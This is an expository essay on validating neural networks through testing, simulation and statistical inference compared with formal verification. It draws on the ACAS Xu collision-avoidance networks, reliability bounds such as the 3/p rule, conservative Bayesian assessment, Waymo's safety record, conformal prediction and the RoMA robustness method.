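# Inductive and simulation-based validation of neural networks, compared with formal verification

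## What it means to validate a neural network without proof

Validating a neural network means gathering evidence that it will behave acceptably in its intended job. Engineers have two broad ways of doing this. With formal verification, they prove mathematically that the network satisfies a stated property for every input in some set. With testing and simulation, they run the network on some recorded or simulated inputs and infer from the results how it will behave on untried ones. Formal verification gives the stronger result where it works, but it works best on fairly small networks and needs properties that can be written as formulas. Testing and simulation work on nearly anything, but it is hard to decide how much confidence good results justify, especially when the network steers an aircraft or a car.

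### A function with no requirements inside it

A trained network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The calculation runs through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. In symbols, a hidden layer $i$ computes

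$$z^{(i)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(i)} z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}\right)$$

where $W^{(i)}$ holds the layer's weights and $b^{(i)}$ its biases. Nobody types these numbers in. A training algorithm starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with a finite set of examples, and adjusts the weights many times over to shrink the error. Then the weights stay fixed.

Anyone with a trained network's weights could repeat its calculation with pencil and paper, but there is no link between the network's parts and its requirements. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how makers of ordinary aircraft software earn certification under an international standard, DO-178C in its current revision. People review the code, test each unit, test the units together, and increasingly add formal proofs. This works because a programmer wrote each piece of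 code for a reason. For example, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry today, as a large collection of if-then rules. One of them withholds advice when the other aircraft's position is very uncertain. A reviewer can compare that rule with a requirement and judge whether it is right.

A reviewer cannot check a single network weight, such as 0.37 in the fourth layer, the way they can check a written rule. Even if the training script and the few lines of code that multiply and add are flawless, checking them reveals almost nothing about whether the network will give good advice. Readable rules can also be hard to validate, since small changes to the TCAS logic can shift collision risk in ways its designers struggle to predict. Aviation regulators face the same mismatch in the development process.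 *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standards require documents at each phase, while machine-learning teams iterate over data.

### The example: a collision-avoidance network

ACAS X is the family of systems designed to succeed TCAS, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS X uses a table of scores that its designers computed in advance by dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible collisions to find the best action in each earlier situation. The table for ACAS Xu's horizontal manoeuvres took up hundreds of gigabytes. After the designers removed entries to shrink it by a factor of 180, it was still more than 2 GB, which is too much for certified avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained neural networks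 that imitate the table but take up only a few megabytes.

Forty-five small networks replace the table, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). In the version that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to verify in *Reluplex*, the system issues the advisory with the lowest score, and each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six layers, with about 13,000 weights and biases.

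These networks have become standard benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes them. They are untypical because they are tiny and because their outputs can be checked against the table, which gives a score for every advisory at 120 million grid points. There is no such table for a network that recognises pedestrians.

### What to check, and against what

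Verification, in the general engineering sense, means checking whether a system meets its specification, the precise statement of what counts as acceptable behaviour. Validation means checking whether a system that meets the specification would serve its purpose. A system can fail verification and still behave acceptably if the specification is wrong, as happened with one of the properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the collision-avoidance networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Their solver found violations in 35 networks, but they concluded that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

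Using the table as an answer key has the same weakness. The best advisory according to the first, large network that Julian and colleagues trained differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points. Yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network led to fewer near-collisions than the table did. They attribute such gains to the network's smoother interpolation between grid points. A specification that required the network to always match the table would therefore have rejected it, even though it performed better in simulation.

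Often nobody can write the specification that formal verification needs. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, lists this among the main limits of formal verification, since properties that concern meaning typically have no formula. "The quadrotor does not hit the ceiling" can be written as an inequality, but no formula defines which camera images contain a pedestrian, so a statement about every such image has no exact mathematical form. A tester can instead collect images and have people label them, but the test then covers only those images.

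A system's operational domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the collision-avoidance network, these are a range of distances, angles and speeds. Its operational profile is the probability distribution over the situations it meets in that domain. Aviation has an unusually concrete form of profile called an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft move when they come near each other. The encounter models used to develop ACAS X are based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, according to Katz, Moss and colleagues. One component generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another moves them forward in time. Knowing the domain is not enough to estimate how often the system will fail, because two operators can fly the same network within the same domain, one over open country and one beside a busy airport,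 and see quite different failure rates.

### Three kinds of claim

A universal claim is that no input in a given set fails. Here is one for the collision-avoidance network, from the ten properties in *Reluplex*. Let $X$ be the set of inputs in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft, with the aircraft's own speed at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. Writing $y_a(x)$ for the score of advisory $a$, the requirement is

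$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad \arg\min_a\, y_a(x) \neq \text{clear of conflict}$$

The requirement is a sanity check on what the network outputs at one instant, which is much weaker than a guarantee against collision. The two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more and are under a second from meeting. In that time, the strongest turn moves an aircraft sideways by roughly 20 feet. Katz and colleagues left for later work the question of whether a pilot or autopilot that follows the advice from further out stays clear of the intruder.

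A probabilistic claim is that failures occur with probability at most $p$ under a stated profile. The usual failure event here is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A reasonable requirement is that the network do no worse than the table it replaces:

$$P(\text{near mid-air collision per encounter}) \le 1.472 \times 10^{-4}$$

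The limit is the table's own figure over 10 million simulated encounters. The final set of small networks scored $1.451 \times 10^{-4}$ in the same simulations. The difference is about 21 encounters in 10 million, which is too little evidence to call the networks safer. This requirement concerns whole encounters, with sensor noise and moving aircraft, whereas the universal one concerned a single output, so a network could satisfy either requirement and violate the other.

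The weakest claim is a search result: testers looked for failures in a stated way and found none.

| Claim | Example | What can support it | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal: no input in this set fails | Never "clear of conflict" anywhere in $X$ | Formal verification; testing only where the set is finite and testers try every member | One failing input |
| Probabilistic: failures have probability at most $p$ in this profile | At most $1.472 \times 10^{-4}$ near mid-air collisions per encounter | Random tests from the profile, with a statistical bound; for small networks, sometimes a formal calculation | A true failure rate above $p$, which tests can only estimate |
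| Search result: we searched and found none | A million tries inside $X$ never produced "clear of conflict" | The record of the search | An error in the record; a failure that turns up later does not make it false |

The last row shows why a search result is easy to obtain but hard to use. The result describes what the testers did, and its value as evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. A blind search can be very unlikely to find one. For example, $X$ fills about one part in 40 million of the space defined by the widest ranges of distance, angle and speed in the ten properties. A tester who drew 10 million inputs uniformly at random from that space would have roughly a one-in-five chance of landing even once inside $X$. Sampling inside $X$ avoids this problem, but the tester must already suspect that $X$ matters.

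Research on autonomous systems uses "safety validation" in a narrower sense. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) and *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) both divide it into three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. "Black-box" means that the tester runs the system without using its internals, so the methods can apply to a network of any size or to a complete aircraft that contains one. Falsification can disprove a universal claim with a single counterexample but cannot prove one. Estimating the probability of failure supports a probabilistic claim.

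### What formal verification takes in and gives back

A formal verifier takes the network's weights, a mathematical description of a set of inputs, and a condition on the outputs, then looks for an input in the set that breaks the condition. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) classifies the methods by whether they compute the set of outputs the network can reach, solve an optimisation problem, or search through cases. There are three possible results. The verifier may prove that no violating input exists, which covers infinitely many inputs at once. It may find a violating input, which engineers can run through the network to confirm the failure. Or it may return no verdict, because it ran out of time or its approximations were too coarse.

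Formal verification takes longer as networks grow because of the activation functions. Everything else in the network is linear, and standard algorithms solve large systems of linear constraints quickly. But each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, and a solver may have to try both when it can't determine which applies. A network with $n$ ReLUs can split into $2^n$ linear problems, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the 300 nodes of one collision-avoidance network. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Good solvers discard most of the linear problems without examining them. The first proofs for these networks took from seconds to days, and the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

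### Deductive and inductive argument

A proof of this kind is deductive, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. An argument from tests is inductive. It generalizes from observed cases to unobserved ones, so its conclusion can be false even when all its premises are true. Inductive invariants belong to formal verification despite their name. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) uses them to prove that a system controlled by a neural network never leaves its safe states.

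A deductive argument can have a conclusion about probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a method that calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe output from the ACAS Xu networks. Given the distribution of the inputs, those bounds follow deductively. But the distribution usually comes from past data, and applying it to future flights is an inductive step.

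As advocates of formal verification often stress, testing cannot prove a universal claim over a continuous set of inputs. Katz and colleagues remark that 1.5 million simulated encounters do not suffice to prove that the networks contain no faulty behaviour, and Christensen and colleagues write that no finite test set can certify correctness across a complete, potentially large input space. This limit matters much less for a probabilistic claim, which allows for some failures and needs only a good estimate of how often they happen. Ten million encounters are a great deal of evidence for such a claim if the simulated encounters occur in about the proportions the aircraft will meet, the simulated sensors and aircraft behave like real ones, and the network on board is the one the testers ran. None of these conditions is a fact about the weights. If an operator moves its drones from open country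 to the approach path of a busy airport, the encounter model may no longer describe their flights, and the tests would then no longer support the old failure rate, even though the network has not changed.

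## What a run of passed tests shows

The simplest evidence from testing is a run of passes with no failure. Suppose the tests follow the operational profile, and the system fails each one with the same unknown probability $p$, regardless of earlier results. We can then calculate what claim a run of a given length supports.

### The 3/p rule

A system with failure probability $p$ passes one test with probability $1-p$, and $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester picks a small number $\alpha$, usually 0.05, and works out how long the run must be for a system this bad to have only that chance of getting through:

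$$(1-p)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 2.996, so the tester needs about $3/p$ passes. To claim at most one failure per thousand demands takes 2,995 passes, which is often practical. To claim at most $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners, takes about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. (Some simulation methods can estimate small probabilities with far fewer runs, by steering towards failures.)

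If a system passes all $n$ tests, $3/n$ is a 95% confidence upper bound on its failure probability. If the whole set of tests were repeated many times, bounds calculated this way would be too low in at most 5% of the repetitions. This does not mean that this particular system's failure probability has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests.

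This rule can also reject systems that meet the requirement. The collision-avoidance networks' table has a rate of $1.472 \times 10^{-4}$ near mid-air collisions per encounter. To show by this rule that the networks do no worse, testers would need about 20,350 encounters in a row without one. Julian and colleagues measured a rate of $1.451 \times 10^{-4}$ for the networks. If that is their true rate, they meet the requirement but would pass this test only about 5% of the time. A system has at least an even chance of passing only if its true failure probability is below about a quarter of the limit.

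### Allowing for a few failures

A longer test can tolerate some failures. If $r$ tests out of $n$ fail, the 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which $r$ or fewer failures would have had only a 5% chance. For rare failures, the Poisson distribution gives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r} \frac{e^{-np}(np)^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

| Failures seen | Value of $np$ | Tests needed to claim $p \le 10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | about 3,000 |
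| 1 | 4.74 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75 | about 7,750 |
| 10 | 16.96 | about 16,960 |

Testers have to fix the number of tests in advance. If they plan 3,000 tests, see one failure and then continue to 4,740, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass. Its overall chance of acceptance rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Tests that produce many failures give a close estimate of the failure rate. The small networks had about 1,451 near-collisions in 10 million encounters. The 95% upper limit on their rate is therefore $1.515 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 4% above the measured rate and slightly above the table's rate.

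### Rates too low to measure

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can measure failure rates below about $10^{-7}$ per hour. They considered a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. With one copy running, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies in parallel, it would still take 114 years, and one failure is weak evidence about a rate. To distinguish this system from one ten times worse, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good one and about a 1% risk of accepting the bad one, testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with the same 10,000 copies.

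Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement, which is called reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$, the level that a flight-control program running ten times a second would need. By this estimate, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding waits ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

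Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts. At very low failure rates, testers could not detect this problem. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and they failed together once in 10 million hours, joint failures would be about a thousand times more frequent than under independence, yet a century of testing would most likely show none. Neural networks trained on the same data are presumably at least as prone to failing together.

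The argument depends on the system being real-time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought such cases had little practical value, because slow systems usually do more work per input and because someone has to decide whether each answer is right.

### How far a clean record reaches

A different way to judge a clean record is to ask how long it is likely to continue. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out with Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate (the prior) and updates it on the evidence (giving the posterior). Let $\lambda$ be the failure rate per hour and $t_0$ the hours of testing without failure. A system with rate $\lambda$ has a chance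 $e^{-\lambda t_0}$ of producing such a record. To represent ignorance, they used a flat prior, $p(\lambda) = 1$, which gives every positive rate the same weight. The posterior is then $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and the chance of a further $t$ hours without failure is

$$R(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without failure, the system has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For a 95% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, it would first need to run for 19,000 hours without failure. The same posterior gives a 95% probability that $\lambda$ is below $3/t_0$, which is numerically the same limit as the 3/p rule.

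Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the flat prior was unrealistic, so they also looked at assessors with real prior beliefs. Suppose an assessor has seen the system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million. They represented prior beliefs with gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, and solved for the ones that lead to this conclusion. One solution gives the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before any test, and another gives it 49.9%, so the test barely changes what the assessor believes.

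In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their argument about twenty years after making it. They noted that faster computers had made very long runs on emulators feasible. The doubt then shifts to the test equipment, especially the oracle, which decides whether each output was right. A billion passes are weak evidence if the oracle cannot recognise some kinds of failure. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ failures per demand, but they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. Their main change would be to say more about how confident an assessor should be in a claim, given that its assumptions may be wrong. They applied this to formal methods too, and complained that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out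 to be false.

### A partial belief, applied to cars

Car deaths are common enough per mile that the test distance required is large but not absurd. A widely cited RAND Corporation study took the 2013 US rate for human drivers, $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per mile. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars' death rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive $3/p$, or 275 million miles, without a death. Zhao, Salako and colleagues redid this calculation with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, part of which the assessor usually has to make up. The conservative version needs only the beliefs the assessor can defend, and uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the most pessimistic answer.

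In the main example, the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car's death rate is at most $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ per mile, a hundred times better than human drivers. The assessor also accepts that no car can do better than $10^{-15}$, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. When the fleet has driven without a death, the most pessimistic prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the other 10% just above $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, where the car is slightly worse than human drivers, because a record without deaths is least able to expose a car that fails the claim so narrowly.

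Write $\theta$ for the prior confidence, $\epsilon$ for the goal, $p$ for the claimed limit and $C$ for the confidence after $n$ miles without a death. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{C}{1-C} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-p}\right)^{n} \approx \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\, e^{(p-\epsilon)n}$$

Prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Going from the first to the second multiplies the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no road miles. One who starts with 10% confidence in the goal has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, many more than RAND's figure. The two methods give the same mileage when $\theta$ is just under one half.

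The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior belief, so the difficulty is now in justifying that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest building cars with a simple safety subsystem that contains no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, so that engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They would then look at how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a sense of how long a record this takes. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past uses, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight, and people must have observed each of those systems long enough to know that it met a target this strict.

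A death changes the numbers sharply. The most pessimistic prior then moves the 90% lump down to $10^{-15}$, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the car having met its goal. For the claim that the car is no worse than human drivers, the same formulas give:

| Deaths seen | 3/p rule, extended | Conservative, $\theta = 0.9$ | Conservative, $\theta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
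| 0 | 275 million miles | 69 million | 476 million |
| 1 | 435 million miles | about 1.6 billion | about 2.0 billion |

The figures after a death depend heavily on the $10^{-15}$ floor, which hardly mattered before the death. Raising the floor to $10^{-12}$ would reduce the 1.6 billion miles to about 900 million.

Conservative inference can also answer Littlewood and Strigini's question about the future. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the worst-case chance that a system handles the next $m$ demands correctly, given its record so far and the assessor's probabilities for any number of ranges of the failure rate. Take a simple case in which the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the system is so good that no failure is likely in either period, and nothing more. After $k$ clean demands,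 the chance of another $k$ is at least the minimum over $u$ of

$$\frac{\theta + (1-\theta)u^2}{\theta + (1-\theta)u}$$

where $u$ is the chance that a worse system would have survived the test. The minimum is about 97% for $\theta = 0.9$, 83% for $\theta = 0.5$ and 48% for $\theta = 0.1$. The dangerous alternative is a mediocre system, since a terrible one would already have failed. With $\theta = 0$ the worst case is zero, so the 50:50 result depended on the flat prior, and a clean record alone guarantees nothing about the future.

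Both papers warn that the most pessimistic prior depends on the claim being assessed. For example, an assessor who finds the worst prior for a limit on the failure rate and reuses it for the expected number of failures may get an answer that is too optimistic.

### What Waymo's miles support

When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven about 20 million autonomous miles. By June 2026 it had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to figures it published that September. Waymo reports 841 (82%) fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Its comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

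Those percentages imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, and about 3 serious ones where they would have had 58. For 3 serious crashes, the table for a few failures gives a 95% limit of 7.75, which is 13% of the human figure, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. A biased comparison is a more serious worry, since Waymo calculated the human figure itself. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the company applies a 32% correction for injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without any correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be around three quarters.

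The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, also independently checked part of the record by comparing 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles. *Rise of the machines* (2026) explains that IIHS researchers read each crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The overall crash rate ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small.

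The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits that the IIHS researchers acknowledged. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's cars recently drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with airbag deployments, which should depend less on whether anyone is inside.

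This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on surface streets in these cities. It does not show that the software drives better than a person would in an equally modern car. Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) point out that the human fleet includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, which could explain part of the difference.

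The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo's total is just short of RAND's 275 million miles, but the record includes a death. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. This death belongs in the comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes that the driver did not cause. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. With one death, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's death rate is $1.75 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile, about 60% above the human rate, so these miles do not yet show that its cars kill fewer people. RAND's rate also covers all American roads, including freeways, so a proper comparison would need a separate rate for city streets.

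Some companies and researchers have looked at a more frequent event, the disengagement, in which a human safety driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues consider a downward trend in disengagements useful for planning tests but unsafe to use as evidence that the car is safe. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss real danger. They may also become less attentive as the car improves, in which case disengagements would fall partly because of worse supervision.

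### When tests resemble each other

Only independent tests count in the 3/p rule, and many test sets contain far fewer of these than their size suggests. A minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, but a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. If 3,000 test images come from 300 scenes, with ten nearly identical frames each, passing them all supports a limit of about one failure in 100 scenes, not the one in 1,000 that 3,000 independent tests would support.

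Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from independence had a large effect on conservative results. That work used a model due to the statistician Jerome Klotz. Its simplest form shows the mechanism. Let the overall failure probability be $p$, as before, but let it rise to $q$ straight after a failure. Failures then arrive in clusters, and a new cluster starts with probability of only about $p(1-q)$ per test. The tester therefore needs about

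$$n \approx \frac{3}{p(1-q)}$$

passes. For $p = 10^{-3}$, that means 6,000 if $q$ is 0.5 and 30,000 if it is 0.9. A clean record cannot reveal which value is right, because $q$ affects only what happens after a failure. Testers have to get it from elsewhere, for instance from failures of earlier versions, or else space their tests far enough apart to make independence plausible.

### Does every change restart the count?

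Developers often update self-driving cars. A common objection is that passed tests are evidence only about the version that passed them, so each update should reset the count of passed tests to zero. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how bad that fault can be. The only remedy they saw was to run the changed program for a long time and see no failure caused by the fix. They also cited evidence that in some large systems, after a long history of repairs, a further fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining a neural network makes the problem harder, because it can change every weight at once and leave no short list of changed lines to review.

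Waymo's statistics go back to 2019, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026), so they average over years of changing software. Only about 50 million of the miles they cover came from the latest three months. If only those miles counted, even a record without deaths would give an upper limit on the death rate of $6 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile, more than five times the human rate.

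Zhao and colleagues reply that the old version's miles still count as some evidence if the assessor has grounds to believe that the new version is no worse. They extended conservative inference to two unknown rates, one for each version, and added the assessor's confidence $\phi$ that the new version's rate is no higher than the old one's. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles required in the main example. If $\phi$ is 1, the new version needs no miles of its own. If $\phi$ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million, and if $\phi$ is 0.8, about 170 million.

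Even with an 80% belief that it is no worse than the old version, the new version needs more miles than the 69 million that the old one needed from scratch. This is because the old version started with 90% confidence that it met a very strict goal, while the new one has only the 80% belief to support it. More miles on the old version do not always reduce the number the new one needs. Past a certain point, they make the old version look so good that the remaining doubt about the new one dominates the calculation, and the new version needs more miles of its own.

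I find this reply convincing as far as the logic goes.

A value of $\phi$ as high as 0.99 is hard to support. Zhao and colleagues suggest libraries of regression tests, which rerun old cases on each new version, and simulated driving before release, which helps only to the extent that the simulator matches real driving. They also describe a design in which the count could remain valid after most updates. If a separately verified safety subsystem prevents nearly all the accidents that the learned software would otherwise cause, the overall rate may stay roughly constant while that software changes. This is only an approximation, because new software will put the subsystem in new situations.

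Moving to a new city raises the same problem, and the same formulas apply with two cities in place of two versions. They rely on the belief that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one, and the IIHS results by city suggest being cautious about that assumption. For some conditions, there is no useful earlier record. Waymo's five areas have almost no snow, as Auto.cz notes, and its safety comparison leaves out freeways. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, the Arizona Daily Star reported. A long record on city streets could not have established how the cars would handle freeway construction sites.

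### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to put a guarantee on a network's individual outputs. It replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability $1-\alpha$, say 95%. To build the set, engineers first set aside $n$ labelled examples that the network did not train on. They score each example by how poorly the network's output fits the true label, rank the scores from smallest to largest, and use the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as a threshold. With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 950th score. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

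The guarantee holds however the network works, provided the old examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions (ignoring ties), so it falls within the first 950 with probability 95%. Independent draws from one unchanging profile are always exchangeable, but a move from sunny streets to snow breaks exchangeability.

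The 95% is also an average. A pedestrian detector could include the right answer for 99% of daytime images and 60% of night-time ones and still meet its target if few of the images were taken at night. The method also still needs a lot of data to guarantee very low failure rates. With $n$ labelled examples, the smallest error probability it can guarantee without returning every possible answer is $1/(n+1)$, so guaranteeing an error probability of one in a billion would take about a billion examples.

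## Measuring robustness by sampling around an input

The tests in the last section counted each input as a single pass or failure. Testers can also take one input that a network handles correctly, make many copies with small random changes, and measure how often the network gets them wrong. They do this because a network can classify a photograph correctly and then misclassify a copy that looks the same to the human eye. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial input, even when nobody made it on purpose.

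### From "any change" to "what share of changes"

Let $N(x)$ be the list of confidence scores that a classifier gives to the possible classes for input $x$. The network is locally robust around an input $x_0$, within a radius $\epsilon$, if

$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon:\quad \arg\max N(x) = \arg\max N(x_0)$$

The notation $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ means the largest change to any single number, so each pixel value may move up or down by at most $\epsilon$. The robustness claim covers every copy of the input within that limit, so a verifier that finds one failing copy gives the same result whether one copy in a trillion fails or half of them do.

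The local failure probability distinguishes these cases. It is

$$p_\epsilon(x_0) = P_{x \sim D_\epsilon(x_0)}\left[\arg\max N(x) \neq \arg\max N(x_0)\right]$$

where $D_\epsilon(x_0)$ is the distribution from which testers draw the changed copies, usually uniform over everything within the radius. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, argue that this suits aviation better than the universal claim does. Jet engines occasionally fail, and regulators accept them if the rate is low enough. The changes that Levy and Katz have in mind are accidents such as a scratched camera lens or a disrupted signal.

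### How RoMA works

By the 3/p rule, showing that at most one copy in a million fails takes about 3 million passes. RoMA, which stands for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, typically uses 1,000 samples. It manages with so few by recording how close each copy came to failing, then extrapolating:

1. Draw $n$ changed copies of the input within the radius.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong class.
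3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails.
4. If they do not, replace each score $h$ with $(h^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$, or with $\ln h$ if $\lambda = 0$, and test again. This is the Box–Cox transformation, and standard software picks the $\lambda$. If the scores fail again, stop without an answer.
5. Take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the scores and read off the share of the normal curve that lies above a threshold $\delta$ (transformed in the same way, if step 4 was needed):

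$$p \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\delta - \mu}{s}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With the threshold, a wrong answer counts as a failure only if its confidence reaches $\delta$. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system would warn its operator about less confident answers.

One example uses an image from CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and 10,000 copies sampled around it with $\epsilon = 0.04$. The scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold $\delta = 0.6$ is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of about 4%.

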